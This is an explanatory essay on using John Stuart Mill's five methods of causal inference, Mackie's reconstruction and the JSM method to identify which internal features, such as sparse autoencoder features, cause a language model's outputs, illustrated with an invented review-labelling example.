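# Using Mill's Methods to Find Which Internal Features Cause a Language Model's Behaviour

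## Mill's five methods and the inside of a language model

Mill's methods are five rules for finding causes by comparing cases. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill published them in 1843, in *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive*, and students of logic and comparative politics still learn them. Mechanistic interpretability is a much newer field, in which researchers try to explain what a neural network does by studying the computation inside it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal.

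Mill's investigator observes an effect and many circumstances around it, and wants to know which of them produced it. An interpretability researcher has much the same problem with a model's output and the thousands of internal quantities involved in computing it. A network allows more access than most of the subjects Mill considered. A researcher can record everything that happens inside it, and can also change one internal quantity and run the computation again. Long before neural networks existed, Mill had worked out in general terms how strong a causal claim observation alone can support and how much intervention adds.

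### The five canons

Mill calls the thing under investigation the *phenomenon*. An *instance* is an occasion on which the phenomenon occurs or fails to occur, and the *circumstances* are whatever else is present on that occasion. Mill uses capital letters for possible causes and small letters for effects, so "A B C, followed by a b c" describes one instance. The title of Chapter VIII of Book III refers to four methods, but the chapter contains five rules, or canons, because Mill regarded the joint method as a modification of the method of agreement.

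The method of agreement compares instances in which the phenomenon occurs. If they share just one circumstance, Mill's canon identifies it as either the phenomenon's cause or its effect. For example, if five wedding guests fall ill and the salmon is the only dish they all ate, we would infer that the salmon made them ill. Suppose a phenomenon a follows circumstances A, B and C on one occasion and A, D and E on another. B and C cannot be the cause, because a occurred without them the second time, and D and E are ruled out because a occurred without them the first time, which leaves A. This inference assumes that a has the same cause on both occasions, which Mill knew could fail, a problem called the plurality of causes. It also requires that A be the only circumstance the two occasions share, which is difficult to establish because Mill thought it "hardly ever possible to ascertain all the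 antecedents" of something that nature produces.

The method of difference requires one instance with the phenomenon and one without it, alike in every circumstance but one. For example, someone changes only the bulb in a dark lamp, and the lamp lights. Mill's own illustration is a man shot through the heart, who was "in the fulness of life" a moment earlier. By Mill's canon, the one differing circumstance is the effect, or the cause, or "a necessary part of the cause" ("indispensable" replaces "necessary" in the eighth edition). The last alternative matters because a new bulb lights the lamp only if there is current in the wire, and the comparison cannot reveal this, since the current was on both times.

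Well-matched pairs are often unavailable. Mill's example is Iceland spar, a crystal that splits a ray of light in two. No other substance differs from it in only one property, so a matched comparison cannot show which property causes the splitting. The joint method of agreement and difference instead compares instances where the phenomenon occurs, which have only A in common, with instances where it does not, which have only the absence of A in common. In the wedding example, everyone who fell ill ate the salmon, and the only thing the guests who stayed well have in common is that they didn't eat it. Mill considered this method a great improvement on agreement alone but inferior to a direct test by difference, because no one can be sure that either group has only that one thing in common.

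In the method of residues, the investigator subtracts from a phenomenon whatever earlier inquiries have traced to known causes, and attributes the remainder to the circumstances left over. A person can weigh a cat this way by stepping on the scales while holding it and then subtracting their own weight. Mill considered the method a variety of the method of difference in which the investigator calculates the negative instance instead of observing it. The calculation is sound only if the known causes have the same effects together as they did separately, and if nothing else left over could account for the remainder.

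We cannot remove some causes to see what happens without them. For example, we cannot observe the tides without the moon, or a body without heat. In these cases we can use the method of concomitant variations, which compares changes of degree. If one thing varies whenever another does, then one causes the other, or the two are connected "through some fact of causation". A household's gas bill, for instance, rises and falls with its thermostat setting. Mill made the last clause vague on purpose, because two effects of a common cause also rise and fall together, and this method alone cannot show whether that is happening or one is causing the other.

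Mill calls both agreement and difference methods of elimination, a term borrowed from algebra. Agreement rules out any circumstance that can be absent while the phenomenon is present, since such a circumstance has no causal connection with it. Difference identifies a causal connection when a circumstance cannot be removed without losing the phenomenon. Mill thought that only the method of difference arrives "with certainty at causes" from direct experience, and that agreement is best used to suggest which circumstance to test by difference.

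### Finding an instance and making one

In the preceding chapter of *A System of Logic*, Mill says an investigator can find a suitable instance in nature, which is observation, or arrange one, which is experiment. He sees no logical distinction between the two, because an instance has the same value as evidence however the investigator got it, just as money has the same uses whether its owner inherited or earned it.

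The distinction is large in practice, and Mill gave two reasons. First, an experimenter can produce the exact variation needed. To learn which part of the air keeps an animal alive, someone has to put an animal into oxygen alone and into nitrogen alone, and neither gas occurs separately in nature. Second, an experimenter can study the phenomenon in known surroundings. Electricity occurs in thunderstorms, but people learned its laws from electrical machines in laboratories, where they knew what else was present. Mill thought this second advantage was no less important than the first, and much less widely appreciated.

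Experiment also has a limitation that bears directly on interpretability. Mill wrote that "we can take a cause, and try what it will produce," but that we cannot take an effect and try what it will be produced by. Anyone who starts from an unexplained effect must therefore begin with observation. For example, a chemist who suspects that light blackens silver chloride can test this by shining light on it. With no suspected cause, the chemist must first compare the occasions on which the chloride turned black to find something they have in common.

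The comparison at that stage identifies an antecedent that has been present in every case so far. Such an antecedent may not be the cause. Day has always come before night but does not cause it, since both follow from something else. The investigator therefore has to produce the suspected cause and see whether the effect follows. Without this test, observation "can ascertain sequences and co-existences, but cannot prove causation". Mill allowed one exception, for cases where deduction from known laws can help.

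Mill's example of a phenomenon that no one can produce at will was the human mind. Minds occur only with bodies, no two of which are quite alike and which mostly can't be explored, so Mill considered the ordinary experimental methods "almost delusive" for studying them. A language model is much easier to experiment on, because its owner can copy it, give it the same input twice, and read every number it computes.

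### What there is to observe inside a model

A language model takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. *Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch 2026) gives a typical formula for one unit, or neuron: max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). The x's are numbers from the previous layer, the w's are weights that set how strongly each of those numbers counts, and b is a constant. Training sets the weights and constants, which are called parameters. GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, has 175 billion parameters. Other parts of the network, called attention heads, carry information from one position in the text to another.

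The parameters stay the same from one input to the next, but the numbers that the layers compute, called *activations*, change. At the end the model assigns a score, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary (50,257 of them in GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model) and converts the scores into probabilities. Subtracting one candidate token's logit from another's gives the *logit difference*, which measures how much the model favours one answer over the other. An investigator can use it to study the size of an effect as well as whether the effect occurs.

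Mill's exception for deduction is little help here, even though every weight is on file and the output follows entirely from the weights and the input. The computer already carries out that derivation each time the model runs, and it produces only the output, without a shorter account of which parts mattered.

Before applying any of the canons, a researcher has to divide the activations into separate circumstances. Single neurons are a poor unit for this, despite being the obvious choice. As Sharkey and colleagues recount, researchers found that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity, and that attention heads have the same defect. As a result, the meaning of *feature* has drifted. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four current meanings: a single neuron; a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons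 that can be strongly or weakly present; an entry in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder; and a node in a circuit, which is a subnetwork responsible for some behaviour. All four are comparable to Mill's circumstances because they are internal units on which a researcher can intervene.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. The idea behind it is that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting their patterns overlap, so that a wider list is needed to pull them apart. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, set out the standard form. In simplified notation, the encoder takes an activation x and computes a longer list of feature values, h = max(0, Wx + b). The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from them, x̂ = Vh + c. Training adjusts W,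 V, b and c to make this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature values multiplied by a chosen constant λ, so every active feature increases the total and the network learns to use few of them. A list of 4,000 activations might become 30,000 feature values, nearly all zero on any given input. A researcher then looks at the texts on which a feature is active and names the feature accordingly, for example "praise words". Cirillo and colleagues point out that the dictionary may not contain the concept the researcher cares about.

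To build a *probe*, a researcher picks a property in advance and trains a simple classifier to read it from the model's activations. Cirillo and colleagues report that probes on a speech-recognition model distinguished categories of words with 85.6% accuracy, and that others predicted the model's hallucinations with up to 93.4% accuracy. These results show that the information is present in the activations, but not whether later layers use it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) therefore classes probing as a correlational method that cannot characterise a model causally, which in Mill's terms means that a probe finds a coexistence.

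An *intervention* sets an activation to a chosen value during a run and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero or an average value. Activation patching uses a value from a different run, and steering adds a chosen vector to push the output one way. In a network that classifies sounds, Cirillo and colleagues took the activation of one early module from a run on a vacuum cleaner and put it into a run on rain. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network's answer changed to match. Mill asked for this reversal, in which the investigator produces the antecedent and the effect follows. However, patching any one of the first three such modules was enough to change the answer, which makes it hard to speak of *the* cause.

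Interventions of this kind take much less effort than experiments on living things. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, observes that many rival theories of causation exist because people outside the laboratory can seldom find out what would have happened otherwise, whereas in a neural network they can set the value and look. Mill's concern that an experiment's effect may come from the means used to make the change, and not from the change itself, still applies. Mueller repeats an example from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. If the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, their average lies at its centre, so replacing them with the average puts the network in a state that no input would produce.

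### The comparison, and an example to try it on

No established interpretability technique is called Mill's methods, and there seems to be no published study that applies the five canons to learned features under that name, so this section compares two literatures. The closest recent work is Pietsch's, which claims that language models themselves learn by a logic of difference-making during training. In Pietsch's account, the circumstances are the words of a text and the phenomenon is the next word, so the method of difference describes how the model learns and is not used to search the model's interior. The idea of giving the canons to a computer has a precedent in *Empirical Discovery in Linguistics*, which treats them as heuristics for automated discovery that eliminate candidate causes until only the actual ones remain.

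Mueller mentions Mill unfavourably, as the source of a regularity theory that ends up equating correlation with causation. That is a fair worry about defining a cause as whatever invariably comes first, but it applies less to Mill's methods. Mill denied that observed regularity proves causation, and the method of difference is very close to the interventions Mueller recommends when an experimenter carries it out.

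An invented example makes the correspondence concrete. Suppose that a language model receives customer reviews and labels each one "positive" or "negative", and that the behaviour to explain is the label "positive". A sparse autoencoder on one of the middle layers has supplied five candidate features:

- A: praise words
- B: exclamation marks
- C: film as the topic
- D: the first person
- E: length

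When the model is given the review "I loved this film!", features A, B, C and D are active and E is low. The model, the features and any figures for them are made up.

| Mill's term | In a language model | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomenon | Behaviour | The label "positive" |
| Instance | One run, with its activations and output | One review and all that the model computes on it |
| Circumstance | Feature | A, B, C, D or E |
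| Finding an instance | Searching through recorded runs | Looking for a similar review in which A is inactive |
| Making an instance | Intervening and rerunning | Running the same review with A set to zero |

Mill's methods fit language models only loosely in places. His circumstances are mostly present or absent, while features have degrees, so someone must decide how active a feature has to be before it counts as present. E poses a problem Mill would have recognised. Every review has some length, which can vary but never be removed, like the heat in a body, so E calls for the method of concomitant variations. Writing a new review counts as making an instance, but changing a single word will usually shift many features at once.

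Mill's point about direction applies here without adjustment. An investigator can set A and observe the resulting label, but forcing the label to "positive" would not reveal which feature causes it, because the computation runs from the features to the label. The search therefore has to begin with recorded runs, which can mislead. Enthusiastic reviewers tend to use praise words and exclamation marks together, so B may accompany the label "positive" in the recordings about as reliably as A does, even if no later layer uses B. Rerunning the reviews with B set to zero would show whether B affects the label, provided that nothing else in the network compensates for its removal.

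## The methods as exact procedures that a program can run

A program cannot run Mill's canons as he worded them. The method of agreement, for instance, needs cases with only one circumstance in common, but any two film reviews have countless circumstances in common. One is that President Nixon had no part in either, an example borrowed from van Heuveln's *A Preferred Treatment of Mill's Methods* (2000). The paper solves this by applying the methods only to a list of circumstances that the investigator has already judged relevant.

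*Mill's Methods of Induction* (1967), an encyclopedia article by the philosopher J. L. Mackie, is the classic short statement of this answer. It shows that each canon becomes a valid deduction if the investigator first states a field, a list of possible causes and the form that the cause may take. Mackie usually gets the credit for this reconstruction, although he names W. E. Johnson, C. D. Broad and G. H. von Wright as earlier contributors.

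The *field* is the set of background conditions within which the claim should hold. Doctors, for example, want to know what causes a disease in human beings who live on the earth and breathe air. For a language model, the field might be English reviews of under 300 words, all given to the model with the same instructions. The behaviour has to occur on some inputs in the field and not on others, and the same goes for each possible cause. (The next section discusses where the list of possible causes comes from.)

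Stating the form of the cause means deciding whether it must be a single item on the list, or could also be a combination of items or the absence of one. Mackie treats a cause as a condition that is necessary for the behaviour (the behaviour never occurs in the field without it), sufficient for it (the behaviour always occurs in the field when the condition is present), or both.

The program then lists every condition of the permitted form, on the assumption that one of them is both necessary and sufficient for the label "positive". It goes through the recorded runs and deletes any condition that was absent when a review came out positive, because that condition isn't necessary, and any that was present when a review came out negative, because that one isn't sufficient. If only one condition is left, it must be the cause, provided that the assumption was true.

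If no condition is left, the assumption was false, and the investigator has to look for candidates outside the list. A false assumption can also go unnoticed. If the real cause is missing from the list but a listed feature has accompanied it in every run so far, the program will report that feature as the cause.

A neural network fits the assumption better than most subjects in one respect. The same input with the same settings gives the same scores, so something inside the network must determine the label. But it may not be on the list, because a sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations imperfectly and the part it misses could determine the label.

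### When a single feature is the cause

The invented review-labelling model has five candidate features: praise words (A), exclamation marks (B), film as the topic (C), the first person (D) and length (E). Since every review has some length, E now means "longer than 100 words", so that it can be absent. We assume for now that exactly one of the five is necessary and sufficient for the label "positive".

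The method of agreement needs only positive reviews:

| Review | A | B | C | D | E | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | yes | no | positive |
| 2 | yes | no | no | no | yes | positive |

Review 1 came out positive without B or E, and Review 2 came out positive without C or D, so none of those four is necessary and only A remains. A negative version of the method uses only negative reviews and deletes every feature present in any of them, since such a feature can't be sufficient.

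The method of difference needs one review of each kind:

| Review | A | B | C | D | E | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | positive |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | negative |

B, C and E were all present in review 4, which came out negative, so none of them is sufficient. D is not necessary, because review 3 came out positive without it. Again only A is left. This pair does not meet the conditions of Mill's canon, because the reviews differ in D as well as A. Under the present assumption, the extra difference does not affect the result, since D was present only when the label was negative.

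For the joint method, several reviews share the work:

| Review | A | B | C | D | E | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | positive |
| 6 | yes | yes | no | no | yes | positive |
| 7 | no | yes | no | no | no | negative |
| 8 | no | no | yes | no | yes | negative |

The positive reviews share A and B, and the negative reviews both lack A and D. Only A is present in every positive review and absent from both negative ones. No pair of reviews in the table would have been enough for the method of difference.

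By the joint method, Mill meant the method of agreement used twice, once on the positive cases and once on the negative cases. Textbooks often describe it as agreement and difference used together, but Van Heuveln shows from Mill's text that this is a mistake, caused partly by the method's name.

### When the cause can be more complicated

The label might easily depend on more than one feature. Mackie distinguishes eight grades of assumption, according to whether the cause may be the absence of a candidate, several candidates together (a conjunction), any one of several (a disjunction), or some mixture of these. Looser assumptions give the program more conditions to consider. With our five features, there are 5 conditions if the cause is a single feature, 31 if it may also be a conjunction, and more than four billion if it may be any logical combination of the five.

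The table gives five of the eight grades. The last column assumes that A is present in every positive review.

| The cause may be | A well-matched pair shows that A is | Agreement among positives requires |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | Necessary and sufficient | For each other feature, a positive review without it |
| One feature, or the absence of one | Necessary and sufficient | For each other feature, a positive review with it and another without it |
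| One feature, or several together | Necessary | For each other feature, a positive review without it |
| One feature, or any of several | Sufficient | A positive review in which A is the only listed feature |
| Anything built from these | A necessary part of a sufficient condition | A positive review for every combination of the other features |

Once absences count as possible causes, the earlier examples no longer single out A. Reviews 1 and 2 both lack exclamation marks, so "no exclamation marks" fits them as well as "praise words" does. A third positive review with both praise words and exclamation marks would rule out "no exclamation marks". The absence of D also fits reviews 3 and 4, because D is missing from the positive review and present in the negative one. The investigator therefore needs a pair that matches in D too, which is the close match Mill asked for.

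Suppose next that the model labels a review "positive" only when it contains praise words (A) and is about a film (C), so that the cause is A and C together. Comparing reviews 3 and 4 can't show that C matters, because both are about films. It shows that A is necessary, but not whether A also requires another feature of review 3. Agreement among positive reviews still works, because every member of a necessary combination is itself necessary. Agreement among negative reviews doesn't work, because if B appears in one and C in another, each is insufficient alone but the two together might be sufficient. To exclude that, the investigator needs a single negative review that has every feature except A.

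Disjunctions have the opposite effect and weaken agreement among positives. Reviews 1 and 2 fit the hypothesis that the cause is "C or E", since review 1 has C and review 2 has E. A positive review with A and none of the other features would rule out this hypothesis, but it would show only that A is sufficient, because other features might be sufficient too.

Even under the loosest assumption, which allows all of these at once, a well-matched pair shows that A is a necessary part of a sufficient condition. That is, some set of conditions that includes A guarantees the label, and the set would not do so without A. A may need other conditions to produce the label, and other sets of conditions may produce it without A. Mackie thinks ordinary causal statements mean something like this. People who say that sweets cause tooth decay would admit that sweets do so only under certain conditions, and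 that other things cause decay too.

Agreement needs far more reviews under the loosest assumption. If there are n candidates besides A, the investigator needs a positive review for every combination of their presence and absence, or 2ⁿ reviews in total. Our example would need 2⁴, or 16. With 20 other candidates, the number is 1,048,576. With 16,384, a possible size for a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, it is about 10⁴⁹³². Most of these combinations would never occur anyway, because a sparse autoencoder is designed to keep nearly all its features inactive on any given input.

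Even the full set of positive reviews would show only that A is sufficient. To show that A is necessary, the investigator needs another 2ⁿ reviews, all negative and all without A.

The investigator can also use such a large collection more directly, by observing every combination of all the candidates, A included, and listing the positive ones. That list is the complete rule. In Mackie's example with three candidates, the rule is "A and B without C, or A and C without B, or B alone". For our five features this would take 32 runs, which is easy enough if the investigator can set the features at will.

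Sometimes two features occur only together. If A and B are both present in the positive review of a pair and both absent from the negative one, the pair shows that the cause is in the cluster {A, B}, but not which part of the cluster is responsible. This can still be useful. Someone who finds that drinking wine causes intoxication has learned something true, even if identifying the ingredient responsible takes further experiments.

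### Several causes for the same effect

Mill called disjunctions the plurality of causes, and they are the weak point of the method of agreement. When an effect follows A, B and C on one occasion and A, D and E on another, C may have caused it the first time and E the second, with A having no influence either time. Mill gives the example of two great artists whose upbringings were alike in just one way. Concluding that this one similarity made them great would be rash, because there are many ways to become a great artist.

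The method of difference does not have this weakness, and it needs only two instances. If B and C occur without the effect, and adding A produces it, then A was at least an indispensable part of the cause in this instance, even if something else produces the effect elsewhere.

Mill thought that numerous and varied instances could restore much of the strength of evidence from agreement. Suppose the effect also follows A, F and G, and then A, H and K. Either A is connected with the effect, or the effect has had a different cause every time, which becomes harder to believe with each new case. Even so, Mill held that agreement could only establish that A is either the cause or another effect of the same cause. The investigator should therefore try H and K without A if possible.

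Variety matters most here. In Mill's view, plurality of causes is the only reason why "mere number is of any importance", apart from the need to check that each observation is accurate. Another thousand enthusiastic first-person film reviews would add almost nothing to reviews 1 and 2. One positive third-person review of a toaster, with praise words and exclamation marks, would add more. Mackie explains that variety helps because a large and very diverse set of positive cases covers a good sample of the 2ⁿ combinations, so if A is present in all of them, it is probably sufficient.

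Mill also claimed that plurality of causes does not affect the joint method. He argued that if the negative cases have nothing in common except the absence of A, no other circumstance can be a cause, because a second cause B would also have to be absent from all of them. This is correct for causes that act singly. Mackie's analysis shows that it fails for combinations, because B and C can each appear in some negative case without ever appearing together. "B and C" could then be a second cause, and the joint method would miss it.

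When an effect has several causes, an investigator can sometimes see this in the data: no candidate is present in every positive case, but every positive case has at least one of a small group of candidates. Mill advises looking for something the members of the group have in common, as physicists did with the many sources of heat. In our model, for example, some positive reviews might contain praise words and others only the phrase "five stars", and both might activate the same feature in a later layer. If the investigator finds no common element, they should provisionally list the candidates in the group as separate causes. Networks may also contain backup components that make a cause look unnecessary, which a later section discusses.

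### The JSM method

Computer scientists have been running a version of Mill's methods since the 1980s. In 1983 the Russian logician Viktor Finn published a formal system for plausible reasoning in the style of Francis Bacon and Mill, which became known as the JSM method, after Mill's initials. Finn wrote it in an elaborate many-valued logic, but it is much easier to follow in terms of *formal concept analysis*, a branch of mathematics that studies tables of objects and their attributes. *Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval* (2017) recounts how researchers later found that the method's hypotheses matched structures already known in that field.

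In a table with reviews as objects and features as attributes, let S′ be the features shared by every review in a set S, and let T′ be the reviews that have every feature in a set T. The pair (S, T) is a *formal concept* if S′ = T and T′ = S, so that neither set can grow without the other shrinking. T is the concept's *intent*. A program can find the intents by taking the feature lists of one or more reviews at a time and keeping the features they have in common.

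*Machine Learning on the Basis of Formal Concept Analysis* (Kuznetsov, 2001) defines a positive hypothesis as an intent of the positive examples that no negative example contains in full. Negative hypotheses are defined the same way, with positive and negative examples swapped. Finn also required at least two examples to support each hypothesis. Kuznetsov drops this condition for mathematical convenience, but the following example keeps it.

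Suppose the model labels three reviews positive, with the features {A, B, C}, {A, D, E} and {A, C}, and two negative, with {B, C} and {D}. The program compares the positive reviews and finds two intersections, {A} in all three and {A, C} in two of them. Both pass because neither negative review contains A. {A} is the *minimal* hypothesis, meaning that no smaller set passes, and {A, C} adds nothing because {A} already covers all three positive reviews. The program returns praise words (A) as the cause of the label.

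The program then receives a new negative review with the features {A, B}. This review contains A, so the program has to reject the hypothesis {A}. It keeps {A, C}, because the new review is not about a film and so lacks C. But {A, C} covers only two of the positive reviews and leaves {A, D, E} unexplained.

Finn's later, generalised version can handle this by letting a hypothesis include *hindrances*, conditions that stop the cause from working. For these reviews, it gives "A, unless B is also present" and "A and C", which together cover all three positives. Six reviews may be too few to justify believing such a rule. As a safeguard, the method says that hypotheses supported by two or more examples should correctly classify the examples they came from. If they don't, the investigator should collect more examples. The first five reviews already fail this test, because the first two negatives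 share no features and so yield no negative hypothesis.

*On Interpretability and Similarity in Concept-Based Machine Learning* (2021) explains how the hypotheses classify a new case. The case is positive if it contains a positive hypothesis and no negative one, and negative if it contains a negative hypothesis and no positive one. If it contains both kinds, it is "contradictory", and if it contains neither, it is "undetermined". These last two results are useful because they show the investigator that something is missing from the examples or the list of features.

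Kuznetsov applies the method to a German motoring magazine's 1999 test of snow chains, using four expensive chains as positive examples and three cheap ones as negative examples. The minimal positive hypothesis was that an expensive chain fits both front and rear wheels, is convenient and is durable. The minimal negative hypothesis was that a cheap chain is a rope chain that fits only the front wheels. The program then classified one of three further chains as expensive and one as cheap, and left the third undecided. Kuznetsov does not compare these classifications with actual prices, so the example illustrates the method without testing its accuracy.

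The chain example also shows how JSM differs from Mackie's version. One of the cheap chains was both convenient and durable, so neither property is sufficient for a high price. If the cause had to be a single property, Mackie's joint method would eliminate both and leave only the fit on front and rear wheels. JSM keeps all three because it collects everything the positive examples have in common. A JSM hypothesis can therefore include features that don't contribute to the outcome. It establishes that every recorded example with all of those features had the outcome.

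Researchers have used the method on more serious problems, such as predicting the biological activity of chemical compounds from their structure. According to *Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval*, they have also used it to date birch-bark documents from medieval Novgorod.

Its main practical drawback is running time, because the number of formal concepts can grow exponentially with the size of the table. For example, if ten reviews each have nine of ten features, and each lacks a different one, there are 1,024 concepts. Kuznetsov reports that counting the hypotheses is #P-complete, and that deciding whether any hypothesis supports a given classification of a new case is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves either kind of problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. Listing all the hypotheses takes time proportional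 to the number of positive concepts, multiplied by the number of features, the number of positive examples and the total number of examples.

Sparse features make the number of concepts easier to limit, but only if few are active at once. If no positive example has more than k of the m attributes, the number of concepts grows no faster than mᵏ, which is a polynomial for any fixed k. For an autoencoder with 4,000 features, of which up to 40 are active at once, this limit is about 10¹⁴⁴. The real number of concepts could be far lower, but the guarantee is of no practical help, so an investigator would have to shorten the list of features first.

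Researchers have already used a language model's features to build the kind of table that JSM needs. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, applied formal concept analysis to 36 sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The objects were 168,964 tokens, and each token's attributes were the features active on it. The researchers wanted to know what the features mean, and did not look for the causes of any behaviour. To run JSM on this table, someone would have to add a column recording what the model did with each input.

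Their results suggest two reasons for caution. First, the features often failed to match the categories a person would list. For each letter of the alphabet, Zhang and colleagues took the most specific feature that was active on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter. The feature's tokens roughly coincided with the letter's in only 5% of cases. The feature for "b", for example, was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". Second, a rule that holds in one field, in Mackie's sense, may fail in a wider one. A rule describing one of these features scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary, where 1 is perfect.

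Combinations of features also often matched categories better than single features did. In a separate test on sentences from Yelp reviews, the best single feature for one-star reviews scored 0.541, and three features active together scored 0.590. Across this dataset and an image dataset, combinations best matched 13 of 15 categories with a standard autoencoder. With a different design, which keeps only the strongest few features on each input, a single feature often did best. These scores measure how well features match categories and do not show what causes a model's output, but they are a reason not to assume that the cause is one feature acting alone.

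### Showing that a feature makes no difference

An investigator with thousands of features also needs a way to rule some of them out permanently. The eliminations described so far do not do this. When the program deletes B, this rules out only B alone as the necessary and sufficient condition, and B could still be part of that condition.

Pietsch describes a *strict method of agreement* for identifying irrelevant circumstances. If a circumstance changes between two instances and the phenomenon stays the same, then under certain conditions the circumstance is irrelevant. For example, if we flip a switch in an unfamiliar living room and the ceiling light doesn't change, we can conclude that the switch does not control the light. The main condition, which Pietsch calls *homogeneity*, is that nothing else that might be relevant changed at the same time. If someone else was flipping another switch,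 we can't draw that conclusion.

Pietsch writes about how models learn from text, so the circumstances are words, not internal features. In the sentence "the English word 'dog' translates to the German 'Hund'", replacing "word" with "token" doesn't affect the last word, but replacing "German" with "French" changes it to "chien". In Pietsch's view, a model can learn this only if the text is varied enough. If two sentences differ in three words, it is impossible to tell from comparing them which word mattered.

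The same logic applies to internal features, but changing one feature at a time can miss a cause. Suppose a model labels a review "positive" if it contains praise words (A) or exclamation marks (B), and a review has both. Removing only the exclamation marks doesn't change the label, because the praise words are enough by themselves. B then appears to be irrelevant even though it is a cause.

Mackie addresses this in discussing concomitant variation, where the cause is whatever the size of the effect depends on. If the effect changes while only A varies, A must be one of its causes. We can conclude that B is irrelevant when the effect stays constant while only B varies, but only if we also assume that the effect changes whenever any of its causes does. A yes-or-no label can stay the same when one of its causes changes. The investigator should therefore repeat the test on reviews without praise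 words and record the logit difference as well as the label, since removing B may lower the score for "positive" without lowering it enough to change the answer.

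## Choosing the behaviour and listing the candidate causes

Elimination can only identify a cause that is already on the investigator's list of candidates. Mill wrote that the world looks at first like one chaos after another, and that we must "decompose each chaos into single facts" before asking which fact causes which. An observer can do this badly by lumping together things that need separating, or by separating things that belong together, and Mill thought the result was sometimes worse than no analysis at all.

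With a language model, the investigator has to divide up the output to get a behaviour and the activations to get candidate causes.

### Measuring the behaviour

The simplest measure of a behaviour is a label. For example, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) scores an answer as 1 if the model refuses a request and 0 if it complies. Labels suit Mill's methods, which mostly need a phenomenon that is either present or absent. But labels don't record degree, so a review that the model barely considers positive counts the same as one that it scores as overwhelmingly positive. One label can also cover different phenomena. A model might refuse one request because it is harmful and another because it lacks the right tool, and a search for what these refusals have in common could find nothing. Mill criticised early thinkers for overlooking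 that what goes by one name "might, in reality, be several phenomena".

The logit difference shows how strongly the model favours one answer over another, but not which of the two scores moved, or whether a third answer beat both. What the investigator subtracts also matters. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studies whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects, and subtracts the wrong verb form's score from the right one's. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) asks models for the first letter of a word, and subtracts the average score of the 25 wrong letters from the score of the right one. An average can hide a high-scoring wrong letter. If the right letter scores 10, one wrong letter scores 11 and the rest score 0, the measure is 9.56, which looks like a confident correct answer even though the model's top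 choice is wrong.

Both measures need a behaviour that shows up in a single token. For something like politeness, a person or another model has to read the whole answer and grade it, say from 1 to 10. Grading makes many more behaviours measurable, but the search will find whatever causes high grades. If the grader prefers long answers, a feature that makes answers longer will look like a cause of politeness. Graders can also give the same answer different grades on different days, so the behaviour appears to vary when nothing in the model has changed.

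In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) advise researchers to ask how much of any finding depends on how they measured it. They note that activation patching results can change with the choice of metric. A sensible precaution is to choose the metric before starting the search, and to repeat the search with a second one.

### Choosing the units

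The candidate causes could be the network's own parts. GPT-2 Small, for instance, has 12 layers, 144 attention heads and 36,864 neurons, and any of these would make a finite list. However, single neurons and heads tend to respond to several unrelated things, and layers are too coarse. Sharkey and colleagues add that some representations may be spread over several layers or heads, so that no single part contains them.

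Directions avoid some of these problems because one direction can involve many neurons. But there are infinitely many directions, so the investigator needs a way to choose among them. A probe finds the direction for a concept the investigator already has in mind. Older statistical methods, such as principal component analysis, find directions without being given concepts, but they can't find more directions than there are numbers in the activation. In GPT-2 Small, the limit is 768 per layer, which is too few if the model stores thousands of concepts in overlapping patterns. Sparse autoencoders don't have this limit, which is the main reason researchers prefer them.

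Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis that could turn out to be false. In one experiment on the prefrontal cortex, neuroscientists could still read information about a task from the activity of many neurons after leaving out every neuron that responded selectively to it. Anyone listing only the selective neurons would have missed this. But other researchers have found single units in artificial networks that both have a clear meaning and affect the output, so neurons are sometimes the right choice. (A later section describes a benchmark that compares neurons with features.)

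### How a sparse autoencoder produces a list

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a layer, run the model on a large collection of text, and save the activations at every token. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, used layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and 300 million tokens.
2. Choose the size of the dictionary, meaning how many features the list will have.
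3. Fill the autoencoder's weights with random numbers.
4. Adjust the weights repeatedly to lower the loss.
5. Read the list off the finished decoder. Each of its columns is a direction in the activations, and each direction is one candidate.

The loss in step 4 is the reconstruction error plus the penalty on feature values, ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁. Researchers usually also fix every column of the decoder at length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could halve the feature values and double the columns, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction. A popular design called TopK has no penalty. Instead, it keeps only the k largest feature values at each token and sets the rest to zero.

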